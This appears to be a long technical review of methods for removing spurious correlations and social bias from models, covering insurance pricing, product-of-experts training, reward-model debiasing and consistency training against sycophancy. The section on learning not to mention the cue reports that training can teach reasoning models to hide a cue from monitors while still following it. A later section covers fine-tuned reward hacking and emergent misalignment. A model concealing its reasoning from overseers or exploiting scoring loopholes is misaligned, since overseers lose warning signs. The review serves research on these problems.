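Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for this problem in photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch on the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches into some malignant images for refitting and testing.

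| Group | Accuracy before refitting | Accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The table doesn't show that refitting fixed a bias about patches, even though the original worst group gained 21 points. The original network missed cancers about equally often with and without a pasted patch. It more likely missed them because benign training images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one. Refitting on equal numbers made the network more likely to answer "malignant", so it found more cancers but also raised the false alarm rate on benign lesions without a patch from 6% to 22%. The jump to 98.6% is also suspicious, because the new layer may have learned to recognise pasted patches.

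Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of the images individual neurons responded to. Refitting set 96% of the weights to zero and switched off neurons that responded only to patches. But it kept some neurons whose response shifted from the lesion to the patch when a patch was present. The researchers warn that such maps may not be accurate.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace much of this mixing to a single step in common image networks. Just before the last layer, these networks average each feature over all positions in the image. Before averaging, a feature that responds to blue is active at one position for a blue wing and at another for the water. Averaging leaves only one number, which no readout can use to determine whether the wing or the water produced it.

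To measure the mixing, they used images that pair a photograph of an object with a digit, which is the biasing attribute. They swapped either the object or the digit for one from another image and recorded how much the output changed. The object's share of the total effect was 69.9% in an ordinary network, 81.6% after DFR, and 95.6% in a network trained without the correlation. Replacing the plain average with a learned one, which can weight some positions more than others, raised the share to 95.2%. They retrained only this averaging step and the last layer.

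Accuracy improved less than this suggests. For networks trained from scratch, the learned average raised accuracy on images that break the pattern from 75.6% with DFR to 79.0% on the digit images, and from 73.3% to 74.6% on Waterbirds. On coloured digits, where the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels, it was no better than DFR.

Even when the features are separate, a new last layer may only partly correct a strong bias. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, choosing shape only 21% of the time when the two conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34% by refitting the last layer on images without their usual textures, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76% to 65%. Training the whole network on the images without their usual textures raised the share of shape choices to 81%.

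### Averaging over the attribute

Refitting needs data that break the correlation. A developer who has only biased data, but knows the attribute for each example, can fit the model with the attribute included and then average over it. Actuaries have developed this method for insurance, where the law may forbid pricing by gender or race but an insurer's other data still reveal them. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices*, compare three prices. Let Y be a customer's claims, D the protected attribute and X everything else the insurer knows:

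best-estimate price: μ(x, d) = E[Y | X = x, D = d]  
unawareness price: μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d)·P(d | x), summed over d  
discrimination-free price: μ*(x) = Σ μ(x, d)·P*(d), summed over d

The best-estimate price is the most accurate but uses the attribute explicitly. A model learns the unawareness price when the insurer leaves the attribute out. The formula for this price contains P(d | x), the chance that someone with these other characteristics belongs to group d, so the model in effect infers the group. The discrimination-free price replaces that probability with fixed weights P*(d), usually each group's share of all customers.

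Suppose customers in group 0 cost 100 a year on average and those in group 1 cost 200, whatever their occupation. The groups are equally large, but group 1 makes up 80% of occupation A and 20% of occupation B.

| | Best estimate, group 0 | Best estimate, group 1 | Unawareness | Discrimination-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation A | 100 | 200 | 0.8·200 + 0.2·100 = 180 | 0.5·200 + 0.5·100 = 150 |
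| Occupation B | 100 | 200 | 0.2·200 + 0.8·100 = 120 | 0.5·200 + 0.5·100 = 150 |

Under the unawareness price, people in A pay 60 more than people in B, even though occupation has no effect on cost. Averaging removes this difference but would keep a real effect of occupation. If working in A added 30 to anyone's cost, the unawareness prices would be 210 and 120, a gap of 90, while the discrimination-free prices would be 180 and 150, a gap of 30. Including the group when fitting the model prevents occupation from acting as a proxy for it.

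The same method works for the earlier hiring model that learned x1 − 2·x2 from prejudiced decisions, since averaging over the group gives x1 − 1 for everyone. But it can't repair a distorted input, such as the test whose scores are two points too low for group 1. Averaging is suitable when an attribute should have no direct effect on the output, but it does harm when the model needs the attribute to interpret another input.

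### What averaging costs

Averaging makes the price less accurate. In the example, the mean squared difference between what customers pay and their expected cost is 0 for the best estimate, 1,600 for the unawareness price and 2,500 for the discrimination-free price. Under the discrimination-free price, customers in group 0 pay 50 more than their expected cost, and those in group 1 pay 50 less.

Competition could make this worse. If a rival charges the unawareness prices, people in B will leave for its price of 120. The first insurer will keep the people in A, who pay 150 and cost 180 on average. A rule that binds every insurer would avoid this problem. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) notes that earlier studies have no systematic way to manage the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

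The averaged prices may also fail to cover total costs. Suppose group 1 costs 300 in occupation A and everyone else costs 100. The average cost is 180, but the discrimination-free prices are 200 in occupation A and 100 elsewhere, which bring in an average of only 150. Lindholm and colleagues point out that an insurer can choose other weights P* so that prices cover costs. In this example, the weight on group 1 would have to be 0.8, which gives prices of 260 and 100, the same as the unawareness prices. Raising every price by a fifth would cover the costs without bringing back the guess about group membership.

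A discrimination-free price can still differ between groups on average. When working in A itself adds 30 to costs, group 1 pays 174 on average and group 0 pays 156, because more of group 1 works in A. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) constructs a case in which knowing the attribute D doesn't help an insurer predict claims once it knows two other characteristics, X1 and X2. Expected claims equal X1, and X2 affects only how widely claims vary. D has a correlation of 0.1 with X1 and 0.9 with X2. The obvious price is X1, but it fails three common tests of fairness. It violates demographic parity and equalised odds because X1 is correlated with D. It also violates predictive parity, which requires customers who pay the same price to have the same distribution of claims in every group. Among customers who pay the same price,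 X2 is still correlated with D, so how widely claims vary differs between groups.

The researchers aren't quite right that demographic parity would force this insurer to charge everyone the same. A price based on 0.9·X1 − 0.1·X2 is independent of D and has a correlation of 0.99 with X1. But under that price, people with equal expected claims would pay different amounts depending on X2.

### Needing the attribute in training

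An insurer can calculate the discrimination-free price for a new customer without knowing the customer's group, but it needs group data to fit μ(x, d). Like LEACE, the method is therefore compatible with the deletion rule in Article 4a, although updating the model later would require new data. Fitting μ(x, d) also requires enough people from each group at every value of x. If occupation A were 99% group 1, the estimate for group 0 in A would be based on very few customers.

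Lindholm and colleagues propose a multi-task network that needs less sensitive data. It computes one representation from the non-sensitive characteristics and has a separate readout for each group, so every customer gets one predicted cost per group. The discrimination-free price is the weighted average of these predictions. Another output predicts the sensitive attribute itself, which lets the network also learn from customers whose group is unknown. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when every customer's group was known. When many customers' groups were unknown, it was much more accurate than an ordinary network trained only on the complete records. The representation may well encode the attribute strongly, since one of the outputs predicts it, but the averaged price doesn't use that prediction.

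Some insurers can't hold the attribute. In *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) propose that a trusted third party hold a version of it with random errors added deliberately. The insurer sends the claims and the other characteristics to the third party, which fits a model for each group and returns the averaged prices.

The errors need correcting, because even a moderate number can undo most of the benefit. Suppose that in the first example, 20% of the customers' group records are wrong. Someone in A recorded as group 0 is then equally likely to belong to either group, so the average cost for such people is 150 instead of 100. Fitting the model to these records and averaging gives prices of about 172 for A and 128 for B, which leaves nearly three quarters of the 60-point gap between the occupations. If the third party knows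 the error rate, it can work out the true group averages from the recorded ones and recover the price of 150 for both occupations. Zhang and colleagues provide estimators for this case and for the harder one in which the error rate is unknown.

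## Training a model not to act on a bias it still encodes

Refitting the last layer can use only the features a network has already learned. A developer who can retrain the whole network can instead change the training so that relying on the biasing attribute no longer lowers the loss. Several such methods depend only on the model's output, so the network can still encode the attribute, and sometimes encodes it more clearly than before.

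### A second model that learns only the bias

Much of the evidence concerns word overlap in MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task with the labels "implies", "contradicts" and "neither". When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the correct label in the training data is usually "implies". A model that relies on this overlap will correctly answer that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor", but it will also wrongly answer that it implies "The doctor paid the actor".

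One remedy is to train a second, deliberately weak model that learns only the bias. It might receive nothing but overlap statistics, or it might be a text model too small to learn much beyond the easy patterns. The main model trains in combination with it, and the developer then discards the weak model. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested several ways to combine the two, including

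product of experts: loss = −log p(right label), where p = softmax(log p_b + log p_m)  
debiased focal loss: loss = −(1 − p_b)^γ · log p_m

p_b comes from the bias-only model and p_m from the main model. The first formula multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the products to add up to 1. In the second formula, p_b and p_m are the probabilities of the correct label, and γ sets the strength of the correction.

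Suppose a pair of sentences has complete overlap. The bias-only model gives "implies" a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each, while the untrained main model gives each label a third. The table shows how much one training step raises the main model's score for the right label.

| Right label | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Focal loss, γ = 1 | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
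| "Implies", as the overlap suggests | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| "Neither", an exception | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

In ordinary training both examples count equally, so the more common kind dominates. The exception counts 4.5 times as much as the common example with product of experts, and 20 times as much with the focal loss at γ = 2.

The small model used earlier to explain refitting shows where this leads. Its best score was (2/σ²)·c + ln(ρ/(1 − ρ))·a, where c is the core feature and a the biasing attribute, which agrees with the label in a share ρ of the data. A bias-only model that receives only a learns the second term. Product of experts adds the two models' scores, so the main model has only the first term left to learn. It ends up with the weights that refitting on balanced data would give, although nobody has balanced the data. The focal loss gives the main model a weight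 on a of

(1 − γ)·ln(ρ/(1 − ρ))

which is zero at γ = 1. At γ = 2 and ρ = 0.95 it is −2.94, so the main model now bets against the attribute as heavily as an ordinary model bets on it. Neither loss contains a term that discourages the network from encoding a.

### Probing the debiased models

Mendelson and Belinkov trained BERT models with these methods, then trained linear probes on each model's representations to detect whether a pair of sentences overlapped completely. Probe accuracy was high for every trained model, so they also measured compression. This is the number of bits needed to transmit the probe's labels without the representation, divided by the number needed with it. A compression of 3.2 means that 1,000 evenly split labels take about 310 bits instead of 1,000. Compression is higher when the probe is more accurate and when it learns from fewer examples.

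The hard test in the table comes from HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to make the overlap shortcut fail. The test contains only pairs with complete overlap where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
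| Product of experts, overlap statistics | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| Focal loss, overlap statistics | 4.0 | 92.6% | 67.4% |
| Product of experts, small text model | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Focal loss, small text model | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

All eight debiased models trained on MultiNLI did better on the hard test than the ordinary model, and overlap was easier to extract from all eight. Raising γ from 1 to 4 made it easier still. Probe results for nine other properties, such as tense and sentence length, mostly changed little, so debiasing hadn't made everything easier to decode.

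These results are good evidence that a model's answers can become much less biased while the model still encodes the bias at least as strongly as before. A developer who judged the debiasing by a probe would conclude that it had failed.

The stronger claim, that models encode more bias as they become more robust, has less support. Mendelson and Belinkov calculated seven correlations between robustness and compression, covering three datasets and three kinds of bias. Six were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, and one was −0.26. Each covers only six to eight models, and none would be statistically significant at the 5% level. On SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind, two of the seven debiased models encoded overlap less strongly than the ordinary model, though both were more robust.

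The study also doesn't show that the debiased models ignore overlap. "Implies" is the wrong answer for every pair in the hard test, so a model that had learned to treat overlap as evidence against "implies" would also do well. The focal loss produces this kind of reversal in the small model when γ is above 1, and a network that uses an attribute in this way would benefit from encoding it clearly. To tell whether a model ignores overlap or uses it in reverse, a developer would have to also test pairs where overlap gives the right answer, or change the encoded attribute inside the model.

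### Attributes that the task needs

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) offers another explanation for the clearer encoding. It separates biasing attributes by whether changing the attribute would change the right answer. Word overlap is necessary in this sense, because replacing a shared word in the second sentence of a pair labelled "implies" usually breaks the implication. But overlap isn't sufficient, since word order also matters. A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for the review to be positive.

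A model that handles overlap properly has to combine it with other information, and a probe can read overlap from the combination, just as a reader can see "not" in the phrase "not good". To test this, Joshi and colleagues compared overlap with an irrelevant attribute, two exclamation marks they added to some MultiNLI examples, mostly ones labelled "neither". The table shows compression for RoBERTa-large, a larger model related to BERT.

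| Training | Word overlap | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced by discarding examples | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

The results in the first column match Mendelson and Belinkov's findings. In the second column, balancing the data made the exclamation marks much harder to extract, but product of experts made only a small difference and the focal loss made none. The explanation therefore fits balancing better than it fits the bias-only methods. Even after balancing, a probe detected the exclamation marks 97.7% of the time.

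Joshi and colleagues also erased each attribute with INLP, the method of repeated projection. Erasing the information about exclamation marks barely affected accuracy, but accuracy on the exceptions had fallen sharply by the time INLP had removed most of the information about overlap. For an attribute like overlap, leaving it encoded is probably the only way to keep the model accurate.

Strong encoding can still be harmful. *MultiContrievers* (2024) cites earlier work in which models relied more on shortcuts that were easier to extract, and how easily gender could be extracted predicted gender bias in classifying biographies. These findings are compatible with Mendelson and Belinkov's if an ordinary readout tends to use whatever is easy to extract, and debiasing changes how the readout responds to it. Mendelson and Belinkov also studied flaws in datasets, not social bias, and they find the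 possibility of a similar effect for social bias alarming.

### Giving the bias its own component

A bias-only model is separate from the main model, so the main model's representation can still mix the bias with other information. Another design splits the representation into two parts, trains one to hold the bias, and passes only the other to the readout.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, apply this to reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to produce answers with higher scores. A reward model that favours flattery will therefore teach flattery. In their method, CARD, an encoder turns each prompt and answer into two codes, z_C for the bias-free content and z_S for the bias. Training minimises

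reconstruction error + β·(mismatch with the expected distribution) + λ·HSIC(z_C, S)

where S is a label for the biasing attribute and HSIC is the measure of dependence that Obliviator uses. The decoder receives both codes when it rebuilds the text. The encoder can therefore keep the attribute in z_S, while the last term penalises any trace of it in z_C. A separate network then learns to score answers from z_C alone.

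To create a sycophancy bias, a tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to training answers so that the phrase usually marked the better answer. They then varied how often it did so in the test data. CARD's worst-case accuracy was 0.63, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary reward model and 0.54 for an earlier method that penalises dependence on the attribute. With a second bias, in which shoe reviews that mentioned colour were positive and those that mentioned size were negative, the figures were 0.60, 0.31 and 0.34, in the same order. Withholding z_S from the scoring network made a difference in this second test, because when they gave the network both codes, its worst-case accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.55 and its average bias rose from 0.15 to 0.42.

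These accuracies are still low, since random scores reach 0.49. In the sycophancy test, the low accuracy seems to come mostly from the small BERT-based model, because CARD stayed within 0.05 of the same kind of model trained without the added phrase. Like LEACE, the method also removes part of the real quality if the attribute is associated with it.

Ng and colleagues prove that the bias-free content can be recovered even without labels for the attribute, if several people rate the answers and no bias is common to all of them. That condition may often fail. If every rater prefers longer answers, the method will treat length as part of what makes an answer good.

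Removing a direction from a finished reward model is simpler but less reliable. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removed a sycophancy direction from five reward models and tested each on four sets of questions. It measured how often a model that had preferred the right answer switched to a wrong one the user suggested. This rate fell significantly in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, in one case from 36.5% to 16.0%. But for one model it rose significantly on mathematics questions, from 75.6% to 88.7%, although the same edit had lowered it on general knowledge questions.

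A related method for images handles several biases at once. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, train one extra encoder for each known bias, such as lipstick and heavy makeup when the task is to classify gender. During the first stage, the classifier receives the main feature vector h plus a weighted sum of the bias vectors b. The bias encoders supply the shortcuts, so the main network has less reason to learn them. In the second stage, the researchers discard this sum and fine-tune the main network with the loss

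classification error + λ·Σ(∇L·l)², where l = b − (h·b / ‖h‖²)·h

The vector l is the part of a bias vector at right angles to h, and ∇L is the gradient of the classification error with respect to h. If their product is zero, a small movement along the bias direction doesn't change the error. Penalising a nonzero product therefore discourages the model from using the bias, but not from encoding it. Dwivedi and colleagues report that the method raised worst-group accuracy by up to 8% and halved the amplification of combined biases. Their claim of provable invariance is too strong, because the penalty is soft, with λ set at 0.01, and covers only small movements around the training images.

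### Matching answers or activations

All these methods need the developer to isolate the bias in a model or a label. With a language model it is often easier to write each prompt twice, once plainly and once with a biasing cue such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" Consistency training then teaches the model to respond to the second prompt as it already responds to the first. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions:

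bias-augmented consistency training (BCT): loss = −log p(y | biased prompt)  
activation consistency training (ACT): loss = average of ‖h(biased prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

In BCT, y is the model's own answer to the clean prompt before training. In ACT, h₀ is the original model's activations, and the average covers all layers, but only the tokens at the end that the two prompts share. Matching more token positions made training unstable.

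Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching activations could work. In a model with 2 billion parameters, they replaced the activations from the biased prompt with those from the clean prompt. Doing this at every layer raised the rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%, while doing it at only one middle layer raised the rate to 65%.

They then trained five models and tested them on MMLU questions. The first three columns of numbers show how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the last shows its accuracy when the user made no suggestion.

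| Model | Before training | After BCT | After ACT | Accuracy before, after BCT, after ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0%, 61.6%, 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9%, 78.7%, 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9%, 66.0%, 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4%, 82.3%, 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3%, 89.1%, 87.8% |

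The two methods worked about equally well on the four Gemma models. On Gemini, which was less sycophantic to begin with, BCT gained three points and ACT made no clear difference. Having the model itself produce the target answers is important. Gemini's accuracy fell to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

During BCT, Gemma 3 4B's answers converged, but the activation distance that ACT minimises rose. Part of that rise may be unrelated to the cue, because the distance compares the trained model with the original one, and any fine-tuning changes activations. Still, a model can evidently give two prompts the same answer while processing them differently. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a later variant in which a teacher model receives the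 clean question and a student model receives the biased one.

### Learning not to mention the cue

As a side effect, BCT can teach a model that writes out its reasoning to stop mentioning the cue without teaching it to resist the cue. The target answer was written for a prompt with no cue, so it never mentions one. A sentence such as "the user seems to prefer B" therefore makes the model's response less like the target, whether or not the model goes on to choose B.

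Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found evidence that this happens. They used BCT to train Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, a reasoning model, on questions that came with someone's argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models on much harder questions, with this cue and five others, such as examples with wrong labels. When a cue switched a model's answer to the wrong option, they checked whether the response mentioned the cue. After BCT, both models mentioned it much less often, for the cue used in training and on average for the other five. A control version of BCT, trained on clean prompts alone, left the rate about the same.

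The evidence for concealment is fairly good, at least in GPT OSS. Mentions could also fall without concealment if training made the cue weaker. Both models were right on at most a quarter of these questions, so some answers would have switched by chance, and a response has no reason to mention a cue that had no effect. With a weaker cue, more of the remaining switches would be chance ones, so fewer responses would mention it. But for GPT OSS, BCT didn't reduce switching on the other five cues on average, and mentions of them still fell. Concealment matters because a developer who monitors the model's reasoning would lose a warning sign while the bias remained. The same argument applies to matching activations, but Imran and colleagues tested only BCT.

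Their alternative is rate matching, which rewards only the final answer. The model answers each version of a question 128 times. Let p be the share of answers that follow the cue when it is present, and p₀ the share that give the same option when it is absent. Each answer to the biased prompt then earns

reward = −(p − p₀)·(T − p)

where T is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model chooses the suggested option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. An answer that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns +0.14. The rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge. The model loses nothing by discussing the cue, as long as its final answers are as they would have been without it.

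On the cue used in training, rate matching reduced switching in both models, though less than BCT did. On the other five cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching helped GPT OSS. BCT made GPT OSS worse at resisting one of them, a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. Rate matching didn't significantly reduce mentions of any of the other five cues in either model. However, it did reduce GPT OSS's mentions of the cue used in training, so rewarding only the outcome may not prevent concealment. Rate matching used only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it required over 16,000 sampled answers.

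### What the model learns about the cue

A user's suggestion is sometimes right, so a good correction would make the model resist wrong suggestions and still benefit from correct ones. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether BCT, ACT, rate matching and a fourth method, which matches attention patterns, achieve this. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions with each method. Then, to questions that a model got wrong without a cue, they added a cue suggesting either the right answer or a different wrong one. Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones under all four methods.

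This follows from the losses, since a model that completely ignores the cue minimises all of them. Consistency training therefore suits attributes that should never matter, such as a name on a résumé, but not attributes the model needs to make a correction, such as the applicant's group in the earlier worked example.

Gupta and colleagues also tried to make BCT selective by using the true labels to choose its targets, but this mostly weakened the whole effect. They cite a more promising approach, in which the cue is right half the time and training rewards correct answers whether or not they match the cue.

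The cue still affected the models' internal computation after training. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to the values they take without the cue, which corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that the cue still caused. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had reduced the cue's influence through these heads but not eliminated it, and a cue in an unfamiliar position could still affect the answer through them. All the training cues came before the question, and when the cue came at the very end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the bias. These were small models that answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

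### When the model's own answers are biased

Consistency training treats the model's answers to clean prompts as correct. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when they aren't. They first fine-tuned models to behave badly in one of four ways:

- Reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored.
- Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow examples such as risky financial advice leads to broadly harmful behaviour.
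- A spurious correlation between what a restaurant review mentions, such as the ambiance, and its rating.
- Sycophancy about arithmetic.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows the average percentage-point change in the rate of bad behaviour for ACT and BCT, with the share of 20 runs that improved in brackets.

| Behaviour | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 (100%) | −48.5 (95%) |
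| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 (30%) | −13.2 (70%) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 (10%) | +10.0 (35%) |

Both methods nearly always reduced the first two behaviours. ACT clearly increased sycophancy, but the increase under BCT could be due to chance. So could both methods' results for the spurious correlation, the closest of the four behaviours to an ordinary dataset bias. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and strengthens behaviour that is stable. They attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues' results to a difference in the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, which seldom flatter anyone in answer to a clean prompt, whereas Africa and Mani's models were already so sycophantic that they often flattered even then. Averaged over the training methods,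 sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama base models but hardly changed in the versions Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

A developer should check the clean answers for bias before using them as targets. In hiring, even a well-behaved model's clean answers may fail this check. If part of a gender bias comes from the wording of a résumé, deleting the name doesn't produce an unbiased answer, and consistency training will teach the model to reproduce the remaining bias whatever name appears.

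## Asking the model to recognise the bias and set it aside

Some corrections depend on knowing the attribute, and consistency training can't teach those. A language model might still make one when asked, if it recognised the attribute, had some idea of how it distorts judgments and adjusted its answer. Prompting requires no labels, training or access to the weights, so it is often the only option for someone using a commercial model. Such requests have had mixed results. In the hiring audit by Karvonen and Marks, for example, instructions against bias stopped working once the prompts became realistic.

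### Race awareness and word associations

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that models become more biased when they fail to recognise race. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which Meta had trained further to behave as a safe and helpful assistant.

The 9,232 prompts came in matched pairs, one implicit and one explicit. The implicit prompts are a short form of Bai and colleagues' word association test, in which the model has to assign "black" and "white" to two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade". In the explicit version, the model has to say how far it agrees that black is more related to grenade and white to walkman. Other prompts contrast pleasant words with unpleasant ones, or innocence with guilt. An unbiased model would reject the explicit statements and pair "black" with the negative word half the time.

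| Prompt | Unbiased result | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Implicit, with a note that the words are colours | 50% | – | 93.6% |
| Implicit, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | 50% | – | 38.5% |

Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model treats "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts as colours, so they don't trigger the caution about race it learned in training. When prompts use names, which make race obvious, the bias disappears or reverses slightly.

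To test this, they took the aligned 8-billion-parameter model's activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts. They inserted these into a question asking whether a blank refers to race or colour, and computed

race-blind score = (rise in the probability of "color") − (rise in the probability of "race")

The score was 0.188 for the ordinary implicit prompts, 0.189 for prompts that describe the words as colours, and −0.345 for prompts that describe them as names. The model therefore seems to treat the ambiguous words as colours.

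They then replaced the same model's activations for "black" and "white" with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white", which lowered implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. The link between "black" and weapons fell the most, from 90% to 57.5%. Replacing activations worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treat the words as racial terms lowered implicit bias further, to 42.4%. Both methods add information about race rather than erasing it.

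### Colour or race

The implicit prompts may measure colour symbolism. English speakers have long used black for guilt and white for innocence, without always meaning people. Describing the words as colours left the result almost unchanged, and using names removed it, so alignment may have strengthened a convention about colours rather than a prejudice. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but an association that meets it is weak evidence of how the model would treat a Black applicant. The "black" and "white" word lists in Bai and colleagues' association test raise the same doubt.

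The evidence that alignment made the model less aware of race is also weaker than the title suggests. The base model's race-blind score on implicit prompts was close to zero (−0.022), which the researchers interpret as awareness of both meanings. But its score for names was also close to zero (−0.038), even though a name like DeShawn doesn't refer to a colour, so the question apparently barely works on the base model. In another test, which translates activations into verbal descriptions, the aligned model produced 74% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model on implicit prompts, but also 60% fewer on explicit prompts, where alignment had reduced the bias.

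Replacing the activations is better evidence, because it changes the meaning directly and the answers change with it. But Sun and colleagues don't report a control that inserts activations from an unrelated phrase, which might also disrupt the association and push the result towards 50%. Before any intervention, the 8B model agreed with 61.1% of the biased explicit statements, so asking it openly about the association didn't reliably make it cautious.

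Besides the meaning of two words, the fine-tuning examples taught the model to bring up discrimination, since one target answer says that Black and White employees experience workplace policies differently because of "corporate bias". Sun and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning early layers works best because it gave 42.3%, compared with 58.7% for late layers, but the two results are about equally far from the ideal of 50%. A better reason to prefer early layers is that the model failed to give a clear answer in only 3.7% of responses after they were fine-tuned, compared with 17.4% for late layers.

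### Noticing a stereotype and following it anyway

A model that recognises a stereotype still has to change its answer. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, tested this by having another model rewrite one step of an unbiased argument to include a stereotype, then making the tested model continue from that step. In one example, the model compares two candidates for chief executive and has to begin its reasoning with the claim that the job requires dominance, which favours the man.

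Feng and colleagues count words such as "Wait", "However" or "But" as signs of reflection, and the tested models used them in 11.8% to 32.6% of cases. Accuracy was low even in these responses, because the models usually went on to justify the planted claim. On CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of stereotyped sentences, planting one biased step lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points. The researchers blame the way language models generate text, with each step building on the text before it.

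"But" is weak evidence that a model has recognised a stereotype. The rewriting model also had instructions to insert an ordinary logical flaw when it found no sensitive attribute to exploit, so some of the failures may have had nothing to do with bias. Without any planted step, Qwen3-8B got 89 of 1,000 BBQ questions wrong, and its reasoning relied on a stereotype in 29% of those cases, or about 26. The problem therefore occurs naturally, but it explains only a minority of the model's errors. (Looking for such admissions also becomes less useful if training has taught a model to stop mentioning a cue that still influences it.)

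Asking four models to review their finished answers for bias lowered each model's average score across six fairness benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks by 6.5 to 13.5 points. Qwen3-8B's score for classifying toxic comments fell from 72.4 to 20.6. But Llama-3.1-8B improved from 33.5 to 57.8 on UnQover, whose questions don't contain enough information to answer. Reviewing for bias may make models less willing to commit to an answer, which would raise scores on questions like UnQover's but lower them when the evidence supports an answer.

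### Training a model to correct itself

Feng and colleagues propose to train self-correction in three stages. The model first learns from 10,000 BBQ questions, each with a biased answer and a good one written by GPT-4o. Training minimises

−log p(good answer | question) − log p(good answer | question, biased answer, instruction to correct it)

The first term teaches the model to answer well, and the other teaches it to recover from a bad answer. The next stage shows the model a fair and a biased continuation of the same reasoning and trains it to prefer the fair one by some margin r. To stop easy examples from dominating, training also rewards a high value of

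J = (Σr)² / (B·Σr²)

where B is the number of examples in a batch. Two examples with margins of 2 and 2 give J = 1, while margins of 4 and 0 give only 0.5. In the last stage, the model starts from a biased answer to an unlabelled question and revises it several times. The researchers train on the final revision if the last three agree.

This training raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 77.5 to 81.7. A review then added 0.4 points, whereas before the training it had subtracted 13.5. On the 1,000 BBQ questions, errors fell from 89 to 26, and errors involving stereotyped reasoning fell from about 26 to 6. The training questions came from BBQ, so the rise on CrowS-Pairs from 68.8 to 71.2 is a fairer guide to what to expect elsewhere.

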